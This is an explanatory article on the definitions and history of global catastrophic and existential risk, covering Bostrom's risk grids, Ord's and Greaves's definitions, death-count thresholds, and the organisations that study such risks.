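# Global catastrophic risk: its definitions, its research field and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute

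## Background: risk, catastrophe and the organisations that study them

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event or process that would do severe harm to humanity worldwide. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Discussions of both include nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence.

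Researchers disagree about the exact definitions of global catastrophic risk and existential risk, and the terms overlap in ordinary use. Some call a catastrophe "severe" if it kills millions of people, while others reserve the word for the end of civilization. Seth Baum (2015), a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, explained on an online forum that his institute used "global catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of catastrophes that could cause major permanent harm, which is close to what some people call existential risk.

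### Risk as probability and severity

In everyday speech, a risk is anything bad that might happen. Risk analysts combine how probable an event is with how bad it would be. The simplest way is to multiply the two, which gives the expected loss, meaning the average loss per year over a very long period.

Suppose a river has a 1 in 10 chance each year of a flood that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that a worldwide catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. Its expected loss is 0.0001 × 1,000,000,000 = 100,000 deaths a year. By this measure, the catastrophe is a risk 1,000 times larger than the flood, even though it is 1,000 times less likely.

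The average doesn't show how much people can learn about each risk from experience. The people by the river would see about ten floods in a century and learn from them. The worldwide catastrophe has about a 1 per cent chance of happening in the same century, so most generations would never see one, and people could learn very little from a century without one about whether the true annual odds were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Estimates for rare catastrophes therefore rely far more on models, analogies and expert judgement than estimates for floods do.

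The result of the multiplication also reflects only what the analyst includes. A death toll leaves out whether the survivors could rebuild, and much of the argument about existential risk depends on whether they could.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Probability and severity both depend on more than the dangerous event itself. In UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015), the United Nations' disaster-reduction office treats disaster risk as a function of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The definitions in PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide on a UN website, come to this:

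- A hazard is a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage or disruption.
- Exposure is the situation of people, buildings and other assets in places where a hazard can reach them.
- Vulnerability is whatever makes a person, a community or a system more susceptible to harm from the hazard.

An earthquake under an empty desert kills nobody because no one is exposed to the hazard. The same earthquake under a city kills many people if the houses are unreinforced brick, but far fewer if builders have followed a good seismic code, which makes the buildings less vulnerable to shaking.

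The distinction also matters globally. *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024) includes a study of volcanoes by Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole, who argue that earlier accounts of catastrophic eruptions paid too much attention to explosive force. They mapped active volcanoes against bottlenecks in world manufacturing and transport, and concluded that even a fairly weak eruption in the wrong place could do harm on a global scale. Although nobody can make a volcano less explosive, companies and governments can decide how much of the world's trade passes near it.

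A single vulnerability can also matter for several hazards. An asteroid impact and a nuclear war are very different hazards, but either could darken the sky and ruin harvests. A food system that relies on just-in-time delivery and stores little food would struggle after either one. Larger food reserves would help in both cases, and people could build them without first settling which disaster is more probable.

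### Four outcomes that people often confuse

"Billions would die", "civilization would end" and "humanity would die out" describe separate outcomes, but writers on catastrophe easily conflate them. Evidence for one is seldom enough to establish another.

Mass death, the loss of a large part of the population, can leave a society's institutions intact. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of medieval Europe's population, but nothing like a collapse of civilization followed.

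Collapse of civilization is the breakdown of the government, trade and infrastructure that let large numbers of people live together, and of the knowledge needed to keep them running. The fall of the Roman Empire in the west is a familiar regional example. The region lost its central government and much of its infrastructure and advanced technology, and Europeans rebuilt states and cities over the following centuries. No recorded collapse has been worldwide. In every historical case, societies nearby kept functioning, so these cases may be a poor guide to a collapse that affects every society at once.

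In an unrecovered collapse, people survive but never regain anything like their earlier level of civilization. No such collapse has happened worldwide, and confirming one would take a very long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that it may be almost as bad as extinction, because in both cases humanity loses nearly everything it might have gone on to achieve.

Human extinction is the death of the last human being. It does not require mass death. In *The Last Man*, a French novel of 1805, Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville imagined humanity dwindling to extinction through infertility.

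The American astronomer Carl Sagan distinguished the destruction of civilization from human extinction in a 1983 magazine article on nuclear war. He wrote that there was "little question" that such a war would destroy global civilization, and he expected it to cut the population to prehistoric levels. He claimed only that there "seems to be a real possibility" of extinction. For humanity to die out, something would also have to kill the scattered survivors or prevent them from raising children.

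As the terms are usually used, global catastrophic risk covers all four outcomes, provided the mass death or collapse is large and widespread enough. Existential risk covers extinction, unrecovered collapse, and permanent losses that may kill few people, such as a worldwide tyranny that never ends.

### Worldwide catastrophe as a subject of study before 2002

Stories about the destruction of the world, such as the flood in the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, go back more than 4,000 years. In a history of the field in Beard and Hobson's anthology, SJ Beard and Emile Torres point out that in such stories somebody always survives, or the world begins again. The idea that natural causes might end humanity for good is much more recent, partly because scientists first had to accept that species die out. The French zoologist Georges Cuvier persuaded them of this with the bones of mammoths and mastodons.

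Nuclear weapons made that thought a subject of research and politics. In 1945 scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Two years later the *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global destruction. It first set the clock at seven minutes to midnight. It moved the clock to two minutes in 1953, after the United States and the Soviet Union had tested thermonuclear weapons, and back to seventeen in 1991 as the Cold War ended. The *Bulletin* itself has called the clock a metaphor, and the setting records a panel's judgement without giving a probability.

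Fears about how nuclear weapons could cause a global catastrophe changed over the decades. An early fear, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, did not last long. People then worried about radioactive fallout. In 1955 Hermann Muller, who had discovered that radiation causes genetic mutations, joined Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists in signing a manifesto. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, with most people dying slowly from disease. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, a series of meetings on science and world affairs that began in 1957 and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

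The next mechanism came from the study of asteroids. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez, a physicist and his geologist son, proposed with colleagues that an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. They argued that the impact threw up dust into the stratosphere that blocked sunlight, so plants could no longer feed the animals that lived on them. Many scientists at the time doubted that mass extinctions had happened at all, and attributed the apparent ones to gaps in the fossil record. Opinion shifted after 1990, when researchers identified the Chicxulub crater on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. The crater was good evidence that a worldwide catastrophe had happened before and so could happen again.

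Beard and Torres say the asteroid hypothesis helped prompt research on "nuclear winter", which the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco named. In this scenario, burning cities would send soot into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight as the asteroid's dust had done, and harvests would fail across the world, even in countries that had not been bombed. Sagan, Turco and three colleagues published a model of this in the journal *Science* in 1983, and Sagan caused controversy by publicising the conclusions before the paper appeared. The asteroid evidence makes it credible that enough material in the stratosphere can starve the animals below, but it leaves open how much soot burning cities would produce and how long it would stay aloft. Sagan conceded that nobody can settle the long-term effects of a nuclear war by experiment.

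Environmental researchers came to the idea of worldwide catastrophe more slowly. Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, wrote in *Silent Spring* (1962) that environmental contamination had become the central problem of the age, alongside the danger of extinction through nuclear war. Paul and Anne Ehrlich warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death; famine on that scale did not arrive when they expected it. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, for which researchers had modelled by computer how population, industry, pollution, food and resources affect one another. They concluded that if the trends of the time continued, the planet would reach its limits within a hundred years. These books described processes that build up over decades, with no single moment of disaster.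 Definitions of catastrophe written for nuclear war and asteroid impacts do not always fit such processes well.

Climate change is the most prominent process of that kind. In 1988, two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to assess the science for governments, and a UN treaty on climate followed in 1992. The panel studied warming and its effects in general and gave little attention to the collapse of civilization.

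By the end of the twentieth century, each of these dangers had its own specialists, but few people studied them together. Exceptions included the novelist and biochemist Isaac Asimov, who surveyed ways the world might end in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), and the philosopher John Leslie, who did the same in *The End of the World* (1996). Beard and Torres nevertheless date the unified field from a 2002 paper by Bostrom, who treated all such threats as a single class and called them existential risks.

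### Effective altruism and longtermism

Much of the field's later money and many of its later researchers came through effective altruism, a movement that did not exist in 2002. Effective altruism uses evidence and argument to try to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. It took shape after the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members give a share of their income to charities they judge especially effective. The movement focused mainly on global poverty at first, and its members compared causes by asking how important each one was, how neglected it was, and how much progress more resources could bring.

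Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that people matter equally whenever they live, and that most people who will ever live may not have been born yet, so extinction would be a far greater loss than the deaths of those it killed. Many effective altruists work on malaria or factory farming rather than the far future, and people can want to prevent nuclear war without being longtermists or effective altruists, as Russell and Einstein did.

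### The organisations

Five organisations recur in what follows.

- The Future of Humanity Institute was a research group at Oxford University that Bostrom founded in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and it closed on 16 April 2024.
- The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is a small nonprofit think tank that Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, after they had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis.
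- The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a research centre at Cambridge University, founded in 2012, that works on biological, environmental and technological dangers.
- The Global Challenges Foundation, which the Swedish-Hungarian billionaire László Szombatfalvy founded in Stockholm in 2012, promotes better global governance and publishes regular surveys of the main risks, the latest by Rockström, Denton and colleagues (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*.
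- Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017) and the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, changed its name in November 2025 to Coefficient Giving (2025).

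## Bostrom's definitions of existential and global catastrophic risk

Nick Bostrom published definitions of existential risk in 2002, 2008 and 2013. The 2008 text, which introduced a book he edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, also defined the wider term, global catastrophic risk. The wording changed each time, and some of the changes affect which disasters count. Later authors have made the 2008 definition stricter when restating it.

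### The 2002 paper

The term "existential risk" entered this field through Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which he wrote a first version of in 2001. He announced the paper in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, on the website of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology. The announcement includes the phrase "what I call 'existential risks'".

Bostrom measured a risk by its scope, its intensity and its probability. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member would suffer, and probability is the best estimate that anyone can currently make. He used three levels of scope and two of intensity, which give six boxes:

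| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

An existential risk is both global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom's "terminal" outcomes include some that are not fatal, such as a lifetime in prison for one person or permanent enslavement for a whole people. "Endurable" means that the victims can recover or find ways of coping. He classed a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, along with a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, although it could be terminal for the cities hit.

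*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls this bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" because it puts historical violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. Bostrom did write that an endurable risk can still be serious and unacceptable, but he also called the worst disasters on record "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", so the complaint is easy to understand. It is mainly about what deserves attention. The distinction itself is reasonably clear, since a war that humanity recovers from is different from one it never recovers from.

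As Bostrom uses the term, a risk can exist even if the feared outcome was never possible. He counts the first atomic explosion as the first man-made existential risk because people at the time worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but the people deciding in 1945 could only rely on what they knew then.

He separates existential risks from other risks because people can't learn to manage them by trial and error, as they did with fires, epidemics and car accidents. Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened, so precautions have to come first, and institutions that developed to handle ordinary disasters may be bad at taking them. Markets may also provide too little protection, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

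Bostrom then sorted existential catastrophes into four classes. Three of them depend on the idea of a posthuman civilization, roughly one whose technology has given its members abilities far beyond those of present humans.

- In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, by accident or through a deliberate act. An example is the release of an engineered virus that is very deadly and stays hidden for a long time before people fall ill.
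- In a crunch, people survive but can never reach a posthuman stage. Civilization might collapse after it had used up the coal, oil and minerals that are easiest to reach, and leave the survivors unable to climb back.
- In a shriek, humanity reaches a posthuman stage but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Someone might transfer a human mind to a computer, where it could improve itself until it was able to take over the world and arrange it to suit its own preferences.
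- In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises and then gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value. A race to colonise space might favour whoever spent everything on further colonisation, until nothing remained for any other purpose.

Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability.

Because the definition depends on posthumanity, it would be a crunch, and so an existential catastrophe, if humanity lived comfortably at today's level of technology for a million years and never advanced further. Readers who see nothing wrong with remaining human will disagree. Bostrom himself noticed that the word "desirable" is also a problem. If a desirable future has to include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world that took eighty years would be an existential catastrophe, since almost everyone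 now living would die before it was complete. He left that problem unsolved.

### The 2008 definition and its numbers

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, acknowledge that "global catastrophic risk", the wider term, "lacks a sharp definition". They use it "loosely" for any risk that could do "serious damage to human well-being" across the world. Their candidates range from volcanic eruptions and pandemics to economic collapse and worldwide tyranny, so the damage need not consist of deaths.

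The book made the term "global catastrophic risk" well known, but its editors don't claim in their introduction to have coined it. Their opening reads as a remark about a term already in use, though it doesn't settle who used it first. Bostrom had been much more direct in claiming "existential risk" as his own.

The editors say that a disaster that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars' worth of damage, as a major earthquake might, would not be a global catastrophe. One that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars, as an influenza pandemic might, would be a global catastrophe, even if some region escaped unharmed. They say the definition is vague between these points, and they saw no need yet for an exact cut-off.

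Ten million deaths is therefore an example of what clearly counts, not a minimum. The upper end of the vague zone is a thousand times its lower end on both scales. A disaster that killed a million people falls inside it, and the editors don't say whether it would count. They also write that global catastrophes have happened many times "even if we only count" those with more than 10 million deaths, which suggests that smaller disasters can qualify.

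Baum, in his 2009 review of the book for the journal *Risk Analysis*, turned the example into a threshold, writing that the editors define global catastrophes as events causing "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more". The figures are approximate, but a reader of the review alone would conclude that a disaster with two million deaths definitely falls outside the category, whereas the book leaves this open.

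Other restatements change the kind of harm. A catalogue entry for Bostrom and Ćirković's *Introduction* uses the book's blurb as its abstract, and the blurb defines a global catastrophic risk by its potential to cause "death and destruction on a global scale". This wording fits a nuclear war, but it poorly describes a tyranny under which most people stay alive. The research group Convergence Analysis, which reviewed the definitions in an online forum post, kept the original phrase about serious damage to well-being and gave no numbers. Several authors have since proposed their own numerical thresholds.

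The editors also use "global" loosely. Their list of past catastrophes includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu, both world wars, the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, famines in British India, and the spread of smallpox and other diseases among native Americans after Europeans arrived. Some of these spanned continents, while others took place within one country. The list also includes the Nazi genocides, although a diagram in the same introduction gives genocide as an example of a local risk. The editors seem to count a catastrophe in a limited area as global if it kills enough people.

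That diagram extends the 2002 grid. It adds a level of intensity for effects too slight to notice, and a "trans-generational" level of scope that includes all the generations that could come to exist. Global catastrophic risks are those in the four boxes where the scope is at least global and the intensity at least endurable. Existential risks are an especially severe subset, which the editors define as risks of extinction, or of a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life "compared to what would otherwise have been possible".

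### What the book joined under one name

Bostrom and Ćirković ask whether a book on so many unrelated dangers makes any more sense than one on "Gardening, Matrix Algebra, and the History of Byzantium". The 22 chapters, by 25 authors, fall into four parts after the introduction:

| Part | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Background | The far future of the universe, evolution, beliefs about the end of the world, errors of judgement, systems analysis, insurance, public policy |
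| Risks from nature | Volcanic super-eruptions, comets and asteroids, radiation from space |
| Risks from unintended consequences | Climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, physics experiments, social collapse |
| Risks from hostile acts | Nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology, totalitarianism |

The editors treat these risks together partly because they share causes of harm. A super-eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war could each darken the sky. In many disasters, the breakdown of social order that followed would also cause much of the damage.

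The same errors of reasoning also occur across the field. For example, people cannot infer that human extinction is improbable just because it has never happened, since nobody would be left to notice if it had. This applies to any hazard that could kill everyone, including asteroids.

For policy, the most important reason to study these risks together is that money and attention are limited. Governments that look at one danger at a time may focus on whichever has caught the public's imagination, or adopt a precaution that reduces one risk but creates a larger one. Baum agreed that researchers can judge which risks are most pressing only if they study several together, and he saw a distinct field emerging from this work. He added that several of the dangerous technologies also have great benefits, so they pose similar problems for regulators.

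The editors concede that their division of risks into nature, accident and hostility is often arbitrary. The damage from an earthquake depends partly on how people build, and the number of people killed by a nuclear bomb's fallout depends partly on wind and rain.

Some hazards in the book turn out not to be global catastrophic risks. According to Baum, the chapter on physics experiments concludes that they pose no credible danger, and the chapter on climate change concludes that it is unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk any time soon. The editors argue that small risks are worth including because it is useful to learn that a risk is small and because the method can be used again elsewhere. They acknowledge that the book should have had a chapter on large conventional wars. Baum considers the loss of biodiversity the most glaring omission.

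### The 2013 revision

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a drastic and lasting loss of that life's potential for "desirable future development". He argued that reducing such risks should dominate efforts to help humanity as a whole.

The word "premature" is new. The last stars will stop shining in about 100 trillion years, and intelligent life probably cannot continue for ever after that. If extinction at any date counted, every possible future would end in an existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls it an existential success if humanity dies out at the physical limits of the universe after realising a good part of its potential. The definition specifies "desirable future development" because a civilization might keep an enormous capacity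 to grow and build while losing any chance of using it for something worthwhile.

Bostrom deliberately chose the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" over "humanity". If people changed so much that biologists would no longer call them *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe, and it might be an improvement. Taken literally, though, the phrase could exclude some cases of human extinction, because the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years and another intelligent species might evolve after humans had died out. Bostrom therefore counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe. He reasons that a successor species is far from certain to appear, and might not have the qualities that people have reason to value.

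He also enlarged the grid and renamed its measures. "Severity" replaced "intensity", and "crushing" replaced "terminal". These are his examples:

| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | Loss of one Picasso painting | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |
| Trans-generational | Loss of one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Short-lived global tyranny |
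| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Loss of one hair | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

"Trans-generational" now means affecting many generations, and "pan-generational" means affecting all or almost all future generations. The 2008 grid had no separate category for a harm that lasts for centuries and then ends.

The new classes of existential catastrophe depend on the concept of technological maturity, which replaces the posthuman stage used in 2002. A civilization is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels.

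- Human extinction is extinction before technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilization might collapse and never recover, or level off, or go on collapsing and recovering for ever.
- Flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that wastes most of the possible value and that nobody can put right. Machines without consciousness might replace people, for instance, and leave a rich and capable world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
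- Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good. Bostrom thinks that the likeliest cause is an encounter with a hostile intelligence from outside, such as an alien civilization.

Extinction corresponds closely to the old category of bangs, stagnation to crunches and flawed realisation to shrieks. The old whimpers are now split across categories. Conquest by aliens falls under subsequent ruination, while a civilization that starts well but is bound to decay through internal competition counts as a kind of flawed realisation.

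Some of these outcomes are more plausible than others. Bostrom doubts that collapse and recovery could alternate forever. If each cycle had a 10 per cent chance of ending the pattern, because humanity either reached maturity or died out, the chance of the pattern lasting 50 cycles would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. A lasting collapse also needs an explanation, since one would expect the survivors to rebuild eventually.

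Bostrom accepts that existential risk is partly an evaluative concept. Extinction and stagnation are matters of fact, at least in principle, but whether a future is "flawed" or "ruined" depends on what is valuable. He gives the example of a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, an existential risk would remain, because the future they chose might turn out to be dismal.

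### A dictatorship that kills few people

If Bostrom and Ćirković are right about how the categories relate, every existential risk is also a global catastrophic risk. A stable worldwide dictatorship that kills few people is a good test of this, because its harm lies in how people live under it and how long it lasts.

If the dictatorship falls after ten years, all three texts exclude it from the existential category, but they describe it differently. In 2002 Bostrom called such a regime endurable, since humanity would recover. In 2013 he classed a short-lived global tyranny as "crushing" but not existential, because it would not affect future generations. The later treatment is better because it separates how badly people suffer from how long the suffering lasts.

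A dictatorship that lasted a thousand years and then fell would be trans-generational, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if most of humanity's future still lay ahead and its long-term potential remained intact.

If the dictatorship never falls, it is an existential catastrophe even though few people die. In Bostrom's 2002 terms, it is a "crunch" if the government stops technological progress, or a "shriek" if it controls a posthuman world and realises little of what that world could offer. In his 2013 terms, it is "permanent stagnation" or "flawed realisation".

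The permanent dictatorship is also a global catastrophic risk by the original 2008 wording, because it does serious damage to well-being across the world. It might not be one under Baum's restatement, because a regime that killed a few thousand opponents and kept the economy running could fall below both thresholds, 10 million deaths and 10 trillion dollars in damage. It would then be an existential risk but not a global catastrophic one, so existential risks would no longer be a subset of global catastrophic risks. The blurb's phrase "death and destruction" has the same problem.

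A milder regime is a problem even for the original wording. If a world government permanently banned further technology but left people about as well off as they are today, the ban would be an existential catastrophe, because the loss would be vast compared with what would otherwise have been possible. But "serious damage to human well-being" suggests that somebody ends up worse off than before. Existential risk therefore remains the extreme end of global catastrophic risk only if losing a future improvement counts as damage.

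### Ord: the destruction of potential

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains that Ord left out extinction as superfluous, since extinction also destroys humanity's potential.

Ord's wording also separates the catastrophe from the risk that it will happen. Bostrom's definitions blur the two because they describe only the risk. Convergence Analysis illustrates the confusion this can cause with a model in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Literally, this means that one such pandemic in ten thousand might cause extinction. But any global pandemic carries at least a slight risk of extinction, so they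 presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause it.

Bostrom's definition does not specify how much of humanity's potential must be lost for the loss to be "drastic". Ord says that most of it must be gone and very little remain, but he deliberately leaves the exact threshold vague. His definition also includes cases in which humanity still has a remote chance of recovery. Convergence Analysis thought that the word "destruction" in Ord's definition might suggest a total loss, and proposed "the destruction of the vast majority" of humanity's potential instead.

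Ord also allows for catastrophes that don't look like disasters. With climate change, he dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come centuries later. A permanent decision to give up further technological progress could also qualify. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. Nobody suffers immediately, but the child may lose most of what life could have offered. The comparison is much less convincing to readers who doubt that humanity's possible future is much better than its present.

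The definition still depends mostly on what "potential" means. According to Convergence Analysis, Bostrom does not say explicitly what he means by it, and Ord says he deliberately left open exactly how the set of possible futures determines potential.

### Greaves: judging before or after the event

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, examines what "potential" could mean. She argues that a definition based on extinction alone is too narrow, since it omits permanent dictatorship and other outcomes that may be about as bad. She then asks whether to judge a catastrophe by its actual or its expected outcome.

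Judged in hindsight, an existential catastrophe is any event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under this simple definition, people living under a new world dictatorship could not know whether an existential catastrophe had happened. If the regime fell in its twentieth year, the takeover would turn out not to have been one. The definition also includes events that nobody would call catastrophes. Suppose someone helps a stranger across a road, which slightly changes who meets whom and so who is later born, and a century later one of those people founds a permanent tyranny. By this definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but thinks it does no practical harm, since nobody could have foreseen the outcome.

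She prefers a definition that Greaves bases on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

where V is the value of the future, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction. The left side is how much C lowers expected value, and the bracket on the right is how much extinction would lower it. Greaves suggests that 90 per cent would do for α, and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

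One of her cases shows why the choice matters. A dictatorship takes over the world and will almost certainly last until humanity dies out, but there is a 1 per cent chance that people will overthrow it. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the dictatorship 5, and extinction 0, and that the expected value before the takeover is 80. After the takeover, the expected value is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 100 = 5.95. The takeover removes about 74 of the 80 points that extinction would remove, or roughly 93 per cent, so it is an existential catastrophe even with α at 90 per cent.

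Humanity's "potential" could instead mean the value of the best future that remains possible. On that reading, the takeover leaves humanity's potential unchanged at 100, because people might still overthrow the regime. Greaves rejects this reading because it implies no loss of potential, and also because almost nothing ever becomes strictly impossible.

Another reading takes potential to be the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. Greaves rejects this too, because people acting as well as they could would not keep a tyranny going, so the definition would leave out the cases that cause concern. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, is equivalent to expected value. In practice, this definition improves on Bostrom's wording because a takeover can count as an existential catastrophe on the day it happens, even if there is a slim hope of escape.

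The definition depends on how "if C" is interpreted. For example, a dictatorship might secretly make itself impossible to overthrow while the public puts the chance of this at only 10 per cent. If the truth later came out, the expected value that people would calculate from the evidence would collapse. But the discovery would not have made the regime permanent, and it would be odd to call the discovery a catastrophe. Greaves therefore interprets "if C" in terms of what the event would cause, not what it would reveal. Because the discovery does not change the regime's hold on power, the chance that the regime is permanent stays at 10 per cent in her calculation, and only the original takeover counts as a catastrophe.

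Greaves's approach drops Bostrom's requirement that the loss be permanent. She imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which the sadist dies and life returns to normal. The loss of expected value could be as great as that from extinction, but it isn't permanent in Bostrom's sense. Greaves thinks it reasonable to add the requirement back, because the realistic cases all involve lasting losses.

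One drawback of judging before the event is that the answer depends on the judge's evidence, so two people with different evidence may disagree about the same takeover without either reasoning badly. The formula also measures events against extinction, so it picks out very bad events only if extinction is very bad. Some philosophers deny that it is, for example because they think preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness. Bostrom's 2013 definition avoids this difficulty because it counts premature extinction as an existential catastrophe whether or not it is bad overall. Greaves presents the arguments for her preferences as inconclusive.

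### Torres: different definitions for different audiences

Emile Torres compared five definitions in *Existential risks* (2019) and did not choose a single best one. Torres recommended defining existential risk as the risk of human extinction or the collapse of civilization when talking to the public. Defining it as a significant loss of expected value might work better for establishing the subject as a serious field of research.

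Few people know what it would mean to curtail the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life, which is a weakness in Bostrom's wording. The public version addresses this by referring to extinction and collapse, which everyone can picture. But it also includes a collapse from which people recover within two centuries, which Bostrom would call endurable, and excludes the permanent dictatorship if cities, trade and government keep working. The version for researchers can include that dictatorship and exclude the brief collapse, provided that researchers can agree on the probabilities and on what makes a future valuable.

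## Later definitions, tested on real and possible disasters

Authors who wanted a firmer definition of global catastrophic risk than Bostrom and Ćirković's from 2008 have mostly taken one of two approaches. Some set a minimum number of deaths, usually as a share of the world's population. Others define a catastrophe by what stops working, such as the food supply, governments or civilization as a whole. The two approaches can classify the same disaster differently, because a disaster may kill hundreds of millions of people without ending civilization.

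### Definitions that count deaths

Bostrom and Ćirković gave 10 million deaths as a clear example of a global catastrophe. That is about 0.12 per cent of the world's 2026 population of about 8.3 billion, much lower than the thresholds in later definitions.

The most common threshold is a tenth of humanity, or 830 million people today. The Global Challenges Foundation notes in *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* that authors have sometimes defined the term as an event or process that would "kill or seriously harm" more than 10 per cent of the population. It adds that a precise cut-off may be neither possible nor meaningful. The words "seriously harm" greatly widen the definition, since wars and epidemics usually injure or sicken far more people than they kill. The foundation does not say how serious the harm must be.

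Forecasters need a rule for deciding afterwards whether an event happened. A series of questions about global catastrophes on the forecasting website Metaculus requires the world's population to fall by at least 10 per cent within five years. This is stricter than requiring a disaster to kill 10 per cent of people, because births continue during a disaster. The population currently grows by about 70 million a year, or 350 million in five years. If births and other deaths carried on as usual, a disaster spread over the whole period would have to kill nearly 1.2 billion people to reduce the population by 10 per cent, or 830 million.

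In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define a global catastrophe as the loss of at least 25 per cent of the world's population, or about 2.1 billion people today, together with severe disruption of "global critical systems" such as the food supply. They allow the losses to build up over years or decades, and they call the risk of a 10 per cent loss with the same disruption a "global decimation risk". They chose 10 per cent because a loss of that size has happened before, and 25 per cent because one that large has not. They say that both figures are partly arbitrary and that neither is a firm boundary.

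The 25 per cent figure comes from older literature on asteroids. Baum (2024), in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, lists a 1992 definition that used it, when a quarter of humanity was about 1.4 billion people. He also lists a 2010 definition from the US National Research Council that set a fixed threshold of one billion deaths. Because the population has grown, that threshold has fallen from about 14 per cent of humanity then to about 12 per cent now.

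In January 2025 the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), the British professional body for actuaries, adapted the terms from *Climate Endgame* for a severity scale in *Planetary Solvency*. The scale labels the deaths of at least 10 per cent of humanity (more than 800 million people) "decimation", at least 25 per cent (more than 2 billion) "catastrophic" and at least 50 per cent (more than 4 billion) "extreme". Unlike Kemp and colleagues, the IFoA doesn't require disrupted systems for the "catastrophic" label. It rates economic loss, climate, nature and society in separate columns.

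That layout is easy to misread. Warming of 3°C by 2050 is in the same row as 4 billion deaths because the actuaries rate both as extreme. The IFoA has since explained that it does not predict that one would cause the other. It compares the scale to hospital triage, where a very high temperature and a failing organ can both be "critical" even if neither caused the other. The actuaries did not plot a path for deaths because they found too little research on how climate, nature and society might combine to kill people on a large scale.

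Death counts make a definition easier to check and let researchers compare very different hazards. But every cut-off is arbitrary, because nothing in particular happens to a society when its losses rise from 9 to 10 per cent.

### Definitions based on what stops working

In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (2019), Seth Baum writes that he tends to define a global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilization. Under this definition, the harm must be severe enough for civilization to fail, not merely suffer losses.

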